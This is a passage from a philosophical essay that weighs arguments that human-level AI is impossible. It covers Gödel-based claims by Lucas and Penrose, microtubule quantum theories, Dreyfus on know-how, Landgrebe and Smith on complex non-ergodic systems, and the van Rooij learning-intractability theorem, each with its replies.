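Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, states the first possibility more precisely as the claim that no idealised machine produces exactly the mathematical statements an idealised human mind could produce. The disjunction then follows quite easily. Suppose some machine does produce the same statements as the idealised mind, and that they are all true. By the first theorem, the machine's Gödel sentence is true but the machine never produces it, so the mind never proves it. The mind cannot prove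 the sentence's negation either, because the negation is false and the mind produces only true statements. No human being could therefore ever settle whether the sentence is true.

The second possibility does not count against the computability premise, because a machine can match people without solving problems that people can't solve. Lucas thinks that Gödel clearly rejected this possibility and so believed that minds surpass machines. Even if Lucas is right, Gödel's theorem does not establish that belief. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes with approval, found it unclear what it means to say that a human mind is a finite machine, or how a Turing machine is supposed to represent a mind.

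In a second paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner examines Penrose's argument about F and F′. The argument applies the words "true" and "provable" to statements that contain those same words. Logicians call such notions type-free, and have to handle them carefully because of sentences like "This sentence is not true", which seems true if it is false and false if it is true. Koellner sets out a natural system of principles for type-free truth and provability, called DTK. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, but neither half of it is. Penrose's argument therefore fails on these principles, and so would an argument that the mind is a machine.

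In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory can express Penrose's argument in a straightforward way. He also constructs a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy leads to a sound argument that the mind is not a machine, but he considers that argument intuitively implausible.

These results show that Gödel's theorems can establish that human reasoning is not computable only with additional assumptions about the human mind, which are either contradictory or at least as doubtful as that conclusion. The results do not prove that human mathematicians are computable. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, contrasts arguments that human thought is uncomputable with the proof that no program solves the halting problem. Everyone who understands that proof accepts its result, but none of the arguments about human thought has won similar acceptance.

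### Quantum processes in microtubules

Since Penrose thinks that the mind is physical, he needs an uncomputable process in the brain, and he looks for it in quantum gravity. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, which is a combination of different states, such as being here and being there. Measurements nevertheless have a single result, and physicists disagree about how this comes about. Penrose suggests that gravity makes the superposition collapse into one of its states after a time of about

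*t* ≈ ħ/*E*,

where *E* is a gravitational energy that is larger when the states differ by moving more mass over a greater distance. He also suggests that the result of the collapse is neither computable nor purely random.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons enter a shared superposition. When it collapses, the result affects the connections between neurons and therefore what the person does.

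When surrounding molecules interact with a superposition, it quickly stops behaving like a quantum combination and starts behaving like an ordinary mixture of possibilities. Physicists call this decoherence. In 2000 Max Tegmark estimated that decoherence would take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a superposition in a microtubule. Neurons communicate through processes that take about a thousandth of a second or longer, so the superposition in the microtubule would disappear about ten billion times too soon to play a part in them.

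Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in the theory, with alternative states that were much too far apart. They calculated a decoherence time of between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, and suggested that ordered water and gel around the microtubules could extend it. Without that protection, even the longer time is only a tenth of what the theory requires.

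In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the physicist Stanley Klein also argued that delicate quantum effects are hard to sustain in the brain, because it is warm and its proteins are floppy and can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. Penrose accepts that neurons fire in the ordinary, non-quantum way. According to Klein, Penrose never identifies any change in the connections between neurons that quantum processes could cause and ordinary chemistry could not.

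Supporters of the theory cite experiments with anaesthetics. In 2024 Michael Wiest and his colleagues reported that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas if they had received a drug that stabilises microtubules. Wiest argued in 2025 that such findings support a quantum theory of consciousness. The experiment is some evidence that the gas acts partly through microtubules, but it did not detect a superposition, and the drug might work through ordinary chemistry.

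Even a long-lived superposition would not be enough for Penrose, because a microtubule that obeys standard quantum mechanics is computable, as a quantum computer is. He needs the collapse itself to follow an uncomputable law, and nobody has written down such a law or observed a departure from the usual quantum probabilities that would suggest one. His main reason for expecting one is the argument from Gödel's theorem. Penrose says he has other motivations, but as Chalmers observes, a reader who rejects that argument has little reason to believe physics is uncomputable.

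### Gödel sentences and practical goals

Suppose Lucas is right that for every machine there is a Gödel sentence which people can see to be true and the machine cannot. The computability premise could still be true, because it requires only that some computable agent achieve goals as well as people do. Lucas allows that a machine may be much better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and admits that the question it cannot answer is a niggling one.

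Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them, since another machine may answer correctly. Lucas replies that this is irrelevant, because he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. But which is superior matters a great deal for the computability premise. Suppose a tea merchant competes with a machine that reasons only with F, and a customer will buy from whichever of them can tell him whether Searcher ever stops. The merchant, who knows that F is consistent, gets the sale. A machine with the consistency of F as an additional axiom would have got it too. People would keep their advantage only if they continually met new questions, each designed to defeat the particular machine they faced, and buying tea, running a company and winning a war do not normally involve such questions.

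A more general ability, to recognise every program that will never stop, would be much more useful. Engineers could use it to check whether the software that controls an aeroplane can ever get stuck. Mathematicians could use it to settle Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a program that searches for an exception will run for ever if he was right. If people had this ability, they would not have spent centuries on the problem. Lucas's argument shows at most that people can accept the Gödel sentences of systems they already have reason to trust.

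Feferman reports that all the mathematics with scientific applications can apparently be carried out in a formal system that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. A computer can use this system, and much stronger ones, to derive any theorem an engineer would need. Finding the proof in a reasonable time may be hard, but that is a problem of tractability, and Gödel's theorem does not imply that people have any advantage in solving it.

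Penrose has a better reason to connect his argument with practical goals. Natural selection could hardly have favoured people for understanding Gödel sentences, so he thinks it favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. If this ability is uncomputable, people may also depend on it when they build a trap or negotiate a price. But to refute the computability premise, Penrose would have to show that no program could do these things as well by other means. Gödel's theorem doesn't identify any practical task that people can do better than every possible program.

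An uncomputable mind could still be artificial. If the brain contains a process of the kind Penrose describes, people might learn to build it into a device. Lucas likewise accepts that someone might create a mind by building a very complicated system of valves and relays, although he would no longer call it a machine.

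## Arguments from know-how, open-ended environments and complex systems

Most of what people do to achieve their goals, such as driving to work, patching leaking ceilings, calming angry customers and predicting prices, has little to do with proving theorems. Several critics of AI start from abilities like these. Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not follow rules. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that algorithms cannot discover new uses for things the way organisms can, because nobody can list those uses in advance. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that people and their surroundings are too complex for anyone to model.

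### Dreyfus on skilled coping

The philosopher Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, most famously in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. The researchers he criticised hoped to give computers human abilities by writing down people's knowledge as facts and rules.

He thought that only beginners work this way. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at. An experienced driver changes gear later on a hill without thinking about it, and may be unable to say how she knew when to. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts respond directly to a situation because they have met many like it. In one of their experiments, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggested to the brothers that he did not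 depend on conscious analysis.

Dreyfus also pointed out that a rule such as "keep a safe distance" has exceptions. A programmer can add rules for rain, ice and impatient drivers behind, but those have exceptions too. The program also has to work out which of its thousands of facts matter at the moment, which is the problem of relevance that Müller and Cannon raised.

Even if the driver follows no rules, a computer might drive equally well by following some. Dreyfus drew a similar distinction when he noted that planets do not solve equations as they orbit the sun, although astronomers can use equations to calculate where they will be. He accepted that human bodies obey physical laws, and denied only that this gives any reason to expect rules for skilled behaviour at the level of facts and situations. The driver's π could therefore be computable even if he was right about how she drives. His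 argument is better evidence about findability, because people will struggle to write down a skill they cannot put into words.

### Dreyfus's argument and learned networks

People no longer have to write know-how down as rules. An artificial neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections until the network gives good answers to a large number of examples. Rapaport thinks that Dreyfus may have been right about explicit logical rules, but that learned networks can model know-how that people cannot easily express. He notes that even the programmers typically do not fully understand the patterns a network has learned.

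A computer running a network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about gears or hills. They are related to driving in roughly the same way as the laws of chemistry that govern the driver's brain. Dreyfus's points about exceptions, and about storing common sense as a collection of facts, therefore apply mainly to hand-written systems.

Dreyfus had another objection that does apply to networks, which is that they may generalise wrongly from their examples. In 1992 the Dreyfus brothers retold what they called a legend about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks hidden among trees. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks in different weather from those without, so the network had learned to recognise the weather and failed on new photographs. Dreyfus thought a network would need something like a human body, with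 human needs and emotions, to generalise as people do.

Networks do make mistakes of this kind, but training on photographs of tanks in all kinds of weather would have prevented that one without giving the network a body. If other tasks require a body, a robot can provide one.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In psychology, an "affordance" is something that an object allows an agent to do. A person can sit on a chair, or stand on it to change a light bulb. One of Kauffman's examples is an engine block, which can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, or something to crack coconuts on. Another is a leaking ceiling, which someone might fix with a cork, a rag soaked in wax and some duct tape.

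Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, claim that set theory does not apply to affordances, so there can be no mathematical theory of them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use a similar idea against AI:

1. Nobody can make a complete list of the uses of things in advance.
2. So an algorithm cannot deal with them.
3. Organisms can find and exploit new uses.
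4. So artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not achievable within the current algorithmic approach to AI.

Jaeger (2023) argues that algorithms are confined to a "small world", in which every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a large one. He concludes that AGI is "extremely unlikely" in the current framework.

Inferring a limit on algorithms from the missing list is doubtful. Nobody can list all the prime numbers in advance either, yet a short program can keep finding them forever. A program could likewise generate a description of every use that people could ever describe, by working through all strings of letters in order of length. Almost all the strings would be nonsense, so the program would also need a way to recognise the useful ones. This is a serious difficulty because the search is enormous, but the missing list does not show that every program must fail at it.

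One way to recognise a good use for something is to try it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a program that imitates natural selection to design a circuit for telling two tones apart. The program tested random designs on a real chip, kept the best and made altered copies of them. Several cells in the successful circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The program had apparently found a circuit that used a physical effect Thompson had not listed or planned for.

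Roli and colleagues could reply that Thompson chose the goal and the range of possible designs, so the program never left its small world. But a fixed set of basic elements does not prevent an agent from handling new things. A camera with a fixed number of pixels can photograph objects invented after it was made. The human eye also has a fixed set of nerve cells, and a grid of dots would be enough for Block's Martians.

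In *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant considers a different objection, that none of an AI system's actions arise from "the historicity of internal organization". The participant replies that this seems to be an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have in the numbers they learned in training and in the text they are currently processing. This answers the objection if it is about the effects of past experience, but it does not address the idea that things matter to organisms because organisms have to keep themselves alive.

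Landgrebe and Smith similarly stress that organisms, unlike machines, have a drive to survive and reproduce, and Rapaport replies that it is not obvious why cognition would require this. A roofer mending a stranger's ceiling can judge a cork or a rag by whether the carpet stays dry, and a machine whose goal is to keep the carpet dry could use the same test.

People do not find all the uses of things either. They had wheels and luggage for thousands of years before wheeled suitcases became common in the late twentieth century. A machine would only need to find worthwhile uses about as often as people do. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repurpose objects. It includes instructions for describing six uses of one part of an object, one for normal life and five for emergencies, with the conditions in which each would fail. But the instructions rule out uses that are "too rare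 or uncommon to be practically meaningful", which probably excludes some of the surprising uses that interest Roli and colleagues.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe runs an AI software company, and Smith is a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI as intelligent as people is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the structure of the book's argument, which in shortened form is:

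1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. It is impossible to model complex systems in this way.
5. So AGI is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that the book gives:

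- The system's parts and boundaries change, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and a part can change its function.
- Several basic physical forces act at the same time.
- The system is non-ergodic, so averages over its possible states do not predict the path it will take.
- A source of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The division between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
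- It is chaotic.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple engineered devices, whose behaviour people can predict from physics and logic. They call a model "synoptic" if engineers can use it to build a system or emulate its behaviour, and "adequate" if it meets specified requirements. An adequate model may be approximate, as long as its errors do not stop it from meeting those requirements.

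They argue that a computer is a logic system, so whatever runs on it can only be a model of a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses a physical mock-up with a mathematical model. A computer does not have to physically resemble a storm to calculate what the storm will do, just as a notebook does not have to be wet to contain the storm's equations. He thinks the book's stronger argument is its survey of the available mathematics, where they identify a range of systems that no known method can model well.

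Some of the seven features are not enough on their own to make a model fail. For example, the motion of three or more bodies under gravity can be chaotic, and the equations generally have no exact solution that can be written down. But Simon points out that NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres across, seven million miles away, with a spacecraft travelling at 14,000 miles an hour. Landgrebe and Smith claim that brains, markets and conversations are much harder to model because even their parts and boundaries keep changing.

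### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make ergodicity the formal core of the argument. Suppose that a fixed rule *T* takes each state of a system to the next one, and that μ gives the probability of each set of states. The rule preserves these probabilities, so μ(*T*⁻¹(*A*)) = μ(*A*) for every set *A*, where *T*⁻¹(*A*) contains the states that *T* takes into *A*. The system is ergodic if

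*T*⁻¹(*A*) = *A* implies that μ(*A*) is 0 or 1.

In other words, the states do not divide into separate regions, each with some chance of containing the system, that the system can never move between. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that if a system is ergodic, then for almost every starting state *x*,

(1/*n*) [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*Tⁿ*⁻¹*x*)] → E[*f*] as *n* grows,

where *f* is any measurable quantity with a finite average and E[*f*] is its average over all states. The average along one long history therefore approaches the average over all the possibilities. In a non-ergodic process the two can differ, or the average along one history may never settle down.

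Tossing a fair coin repeatedly is ergodic. In the long run, one person gets heads half the time, and on any given toss about half of a large crowd gets heads. The process is non-ergodic if each person first draws a coin from a bag containing one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, and then keeps tossing that coin. About half of the crowd still gets heads on any given toss, but each person gets only heads or only tails.

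Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many good rounds as bad ones. One of each turns £100 into £90, so the typical multiplier per round is

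√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth of someone who started with £100 is about £13,150, but a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has 52p. Only about 14% of players end with more than they started with, and a few enormous winners pull up the average.

A manager who judged the gamble by the average of 1.05 would probably ruin herself. Although the gamble is non-ergodic, a computer can easily calculate both averages and find a better strategy, and a very short program can play it well. If the player stakes only a quarter of her wealth each time, a good round multiplies her total wealth by 1.125 and a bad one by 0.9. After 50 rounds of each kind, her £100 becomes about £186.

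Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. They are right that a market's multipliers are not given in advance. But then the lack of regularity causes the difficulty, and a non-ergodic process can still be regular.

### From ergodicity to machine learning

In supervised learning, a training method adjusts a program *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

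*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is the right answer for the input *xᵢ* and ℓ measures how far the program's answer is from it. The programmers actually want a low expected error on new cases. The usual mathematical guarantees that a low *R̂* will bring this about assume that the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human intelligence and its surroundings, because they are complex and non-ergodic. For example, a program might learn to trade tea from ten years of peacetime prices before a war closes the main shipping route. Its excellent record on the old prices would not guarantee that it trades well at the new ones.

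This is a real problem, but it differs from non-ergodicity. With the coins in the bag, no probability ever changes, and a program that has seen one toss can predict all the others. A perfectly regular cycle of seasons, on the other hand, is ergodic, since a long enough record contains every season in the right proportion, but a program trained only on summer temperatures would still do badly in winter.

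The lack of a guarantee also does not show that the program will fail. It may have learned something that still holds, for example that prices rise when supplies run short. It can keep learning, like the player in the coin game who starts to guess "two" after seeing too many heads. No agent can adapt to changes that have no pattern. If the changes have a pattern that people can use, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason to think that no program could use it.

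They make similar points about the universal approximation theorem, according to which a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as accurately as desired. They accept that this makes networks expressive enough. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, and they object that it covers only fixed functions and bounded ranges, whereas nature keeps changing.

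They are right about training. The other objection is weaker. An agent's π can stay fixed while its behaviour changes, as it does for the player in the coin game, and the agent's limited lifespan and senses bound its possible histories.

### What Landgrebe and Smith concede

Their answer to the argument from physics matters most for the computability premise. They point out that Deutsch's principle is unproven, but add that "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". Their objection is that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. To emulate a brain by solving its quantum equations, scientists would need the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings the brain exchanges energy and information with.

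Their argument is therefore about whether we can find an algorithm for intelligent behaviour. They do not believe in a non-physical mind or propose an uncomputable process of the kind Penrose looks for. They say their view is compatible with the possibility of simulating a brain in principle.

In the same paper they write that processes which "cannot be mathematically modelled are not computable". If "cannot be mathematically modelled" means that nobody can find the model, this does not follow in the standard sense of "computable". The function *g* about twin primes is computable, although nobody knows which program computes it.

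The claim that people cannot find a way to build AGI could still be enough to refute many arguments about AI risk. But Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI, and it is much harder to show that people will never find a way than to show that they don't know how to find one now.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport presses this point by distinguishing the "epistemic cannot", that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, from the "logical cannot", that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean that modelling these systems is impossible for mathematical reasons, and compare this to the impossibility of solving the halting problem. But they offer no comparable proof for complex systems, and Rapaport says that they use evidence for the epistemic claim to support the logical one.

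The book accepts that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But it says the required advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport is unconvinced by the appeal to authority, and points out that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

He also doubts that AGI requires such accurate models. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers lack. A balloonist does not track every atom of gas in her balloon, which would only distract her. Rapaport thinks that partial models may be necessary to act at all, since an agent that tried to take everything into account would be overwhelmed.

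Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for perfection. They say that mathematics captures only regularities, and that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation. Their definition allows an adequate model to be approximate, so Rapaport overstates their position when he says that "adequate" means "perfect" for them. But allowing approximation also makes their conclusion harder to establish. If a machine only has to buy tea about as well as a good merchant does, they have to show that every possible approximation would be too poor for that.

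### Simon's reply

Simon divides the case against computational minds into two arguments, one about coping and one about emulation. The coping argument is that people cope with complex systems that no computer can model adequately, so they cannot be coping by computation.

He replies that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the stock market and elections, people do not cope. They cannot tell whether it will be raining in their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters accidentally elect con-men. If coping only means muddling through, a computer might do it too, with rules of thumb and rough statistics.

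Landgrebe and Smith deny that their book contains this argument about coping and say it is Simon's own. But in their 2026 paper they write that brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes that mathematics cannot model, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. So Simon's question about how well people really respond is still relevant.

The argument against emulation is that the brain is too complex to model. Simon grants this for the sake of argument, but distinguishes copying a particular brain from producing something of the same general kind. His example is a weather simulation whose hurricanes behave as hurricanes typically do, even though they occur at the wrong times. Similarly, a computer facing a hard decision might make a different choice from Simon's that is just as good.

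He also compares AI to the drum machines of the 1980s. The SP-1200 could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing, so a listener could tell the difference, but the results were still music. To deny this, someone would have to show that the missing variations were essential to music. Similarly, a critic of AI has to show that the features of human brains that AI can't reproduce are essential to intelligence.

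In a review of the book, Simon (2023) considers a weaker claim that Landgrebe and Smith might make, that an intelligent system must at least be complex in their sense. He replies that computers can already run systems with many of the seven features. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules produce patterns whose behaviour people often cannot discover without running them. Training a neural network can be chaotic and non-ergodic, since it can get stuck in one of many solutions. Landgrebe and Smith respond that programs like the Game of Life only mimic some of the output of a complex system. This may be true, but the computability premise is about output.

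### Why the limits also apply to people

An agent can often act well without predicting much. A thermostat keeps a house warm through storms that no meteorologist could have forecast a month earlier, because it only has to react to the current temperature. Umbrellas, insurance, spare tyres and savings also help people achieve goals without knowing what will happen. None of these methods requires a model of the whole environment, and a computer could use any of them.

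Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment, and would only reproduce one course of events out of many. But a tea merchant cannot predict the war that closes her shipping route either. When it comes, she telephones other suppliers, raises her prices and apologises to her customers. If a simulation of her brain did the same things, it would cope as well as she does, even if it could not predict the war.

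They could reply that people have a special ability to deal with the unexpected, and they say that the brain can respond suitably to such events "without any preparation". This is not quite right, since people spend years learning as they grow up, and they inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution in changing conditions. Still, adults often adapt to new situations after seeing very little, and a machine that needed thousands of examples of every new kind of emergency would be at a serious disadvantage.

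To show that this advantage limits all computable agents, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something the merchant does in her response that no program could do. They cannot do so with their argument about models, because the merchant has no adequate model of the market either. If she can succeed without one, a machine might too. If her success depends on physical processes in her brain, Landgrebe and Smith have already conceded that those processes would be computable once someone knew what they were.

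## Whether the program can be found

Landgrebe and Smith accept that brain processes would be computable once someone knew what they were, but they have no proof that people will never know. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a proof of roughly this kind. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and their argument would apply even if all of it were tractable. But they argue that nobody could find a program for it by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, human behaviour is an example of what Kalai suggested to Aaronson, a task that an efficient program could do even though nobody could find that program.

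### NP-hard problems

Computer scientists call a method quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, such as sudoku on grids of any size. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), a quick method for problems like these would make it easy to plan the world's shipping routes, break state-of-the-art encryption and automate mathematical proofs. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists.

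The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is to prove that a quick method for solving it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. This is a reduction, like the one that turned a perfect star-checker into a perfect halting-checker.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

The theorem is about a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She collects examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her examples contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

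Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a random situation that takes *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains the ones a person might display in *s*. The fraction |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like. If people might give any of 2 replies out of a possible 100, for example, the program has to do slightly better than 2%. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The same limit applies to the chance that Ingenia's method succeeds, so the method may fail most of the time.

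The old problem in the reduction is called Perfect-vs-Chance, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, on standard assumptions. Someone supplies examples that each consist of a string of *n* bits and a label, 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. The proof then runs as follows:

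1. Suppose Ingenia has a quick learning method.
2. Give it Hirahara's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best one will very probably beat chance. If no program of the permitted length beats chance, this one won't either.
5. The test results therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no quick learning method.

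Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real engineers face a task at least as hard as Ingenia's, because they have worse data. They say any AI system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" at best, and they reject the claim that human-level AI will inevitably arrive soon. They also think learning one ability at a time would not help, because a tractable way to learn the parts and combine them would be a tractable way to learn the whole, which they argue does not exist.

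They also argue that nobody can call success inevitable without a tractable method that provably succeeds. This may be a fair answer to people who are certain that human-level AI is coming. But arguments about risk usually require only a reasonable chance, and Chappell's argument requires only a 1% chance.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, whereas Hirahara's examples can come from any source a computer can sample quickly. A method might succeed on human behaviour but fail on examples from other sources, in which case there is no contradiction. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; records of people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

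In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to succeed regardless of where the examples come from. With that requirement the proof works, but it shows only that no quick method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition, as well as to human-like AI. It would show that nobody could train a program to label them, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton did so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

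The theorem's low standard causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are all possible strings of 20 characters. Almost all of the strings are gibberish, so a random one has practically no chance of being human-like. A program that always types "I don't know, sorry." would do far better, because people give this answer to many questions. One line of code therefore meets the standard for real human replies, even though no quick method meets it for every possible source of examples.

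Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof by picking out a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People with pencil and paper can, for example, encrypt messages using a secret list of random shifts like the dead spy's, and no program could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the list. He replies that this failure is not interesting, because nobody could succeed once the relevant information has been removed from the examples.

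The computability premise does not require an AI to imitate people. An AI that needed to send secret messages could make its own list of shifts. A chess program that always played better moves than any human would fail Ingenia's standard, which accepts only what people might do. Even a correct proof about imitation would not rule out people finding a program for goal-achieving behaviour by some other method, such as letting a program practise and keeping what works.

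Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A version of his reply was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered it in print.

### Hard problems with easy cases

An NP-hard problem has infinitely many cases, and its hardness implies only that no quick method solves all of them. Suppose a host has a list of conditions about who comes to a party and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. This is NP-hard in general, but there is a quick method if each condition mentions at most two people, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "if Bob comes, Cath stays away". The host assumes that Ann comes and follows the consequences from guest to guest. If they clash, she assumes that Ann stays away, and if that leads to a clash too, no guest list will work. If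 there is no clash, she never needs to revisit the decisions she has made so far.

Guerzhoy uses this example, stated in terms of logic, to explain what is missing from the theorem. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, one has to show that this particular case is hard, not just that it belongs to a family that includes hard cases.

Cases without such a simple structure can be manageable too. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-making problem. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a blog about computational complexity, claims that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, without breaking encryption. Encryption is hard to break because its designers try to remove every pattern that could help an attacker,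 whereas photographs, conversations and tea prices are full of patterns.

Any learning method has to favour some patterns over others before it sees the examples, a preference called its inductive bias. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat's ear in one corner can recognise it in another. This bias is a large advantage on photographs, though it would be none on average over all possible problems. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover suitable biases for human-level AI, and says only that nobody has proved they won't.

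In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved another limit on learning. In his set-up, a learner sees an unknown function's input-output pairs one at a time and keeps guessing which program computes the function. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program. Gold proved that no single learner succeeds for every computable function. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that one learner can succeed for all of them if each example also comes with a rough upper limit on how long the computation took. The learner can then reject a candidate program that takes too long, instead of waiting for one that may run for ever.

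This learner may still be useless in practice. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that the number of examples it needs can grow faster than any fixed power of the program's size, even for functions that are very quick to compute and even if the learner can watch the steps of the computation. But this result, too, is about a whole class of functions, so we can infer little from it about how hard a particular one is to learn.

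### Evolution and children as successful searches

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from evolution against the view that producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process. Anyone who holds this view and also believes that humans are physical and were produced by physical processes has to conclude either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an unlikely event happened.

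An easier reply is to deny that the problem is intractable in this case. Evolution only had to find one of the designs that work, through a series of changes that were mostly useful at the time, rather than solve every search problem of a certain kind.

Because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described, we cannot rule out that evolution found intelligence by luck, and it had an entire planet and billions of years to search. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that the search can succeed at all than that people can complete it. But people have the foresight that Chalmers mentioned, and a huge written record of intelligent behaviour to learn from.

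Children are a better example for the theorem about Ingenia. Within a few years they learn to act like the people around them, from far fewer words than a large language model is trained on. Evolution has adapted their brains to the task, but Ingenia may use any method, including the one in a child's brain. If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, at least one suitable learning method already exists, although engineers may not know how to copy it.

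### The argument from existing systems

A more direct way to show that a program can be found is to find one. If a system running on digital computers does something, a Turing machine could do it too, with coin tosses if the system uses random numbers. Evidently the computation was tractable, since the system finished it, and people or their training methods were able to find the program. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of physics or of the mind. It applies only to what the system does without human help, because a person who corrects the system halfway through might be contributing something the system lacks.

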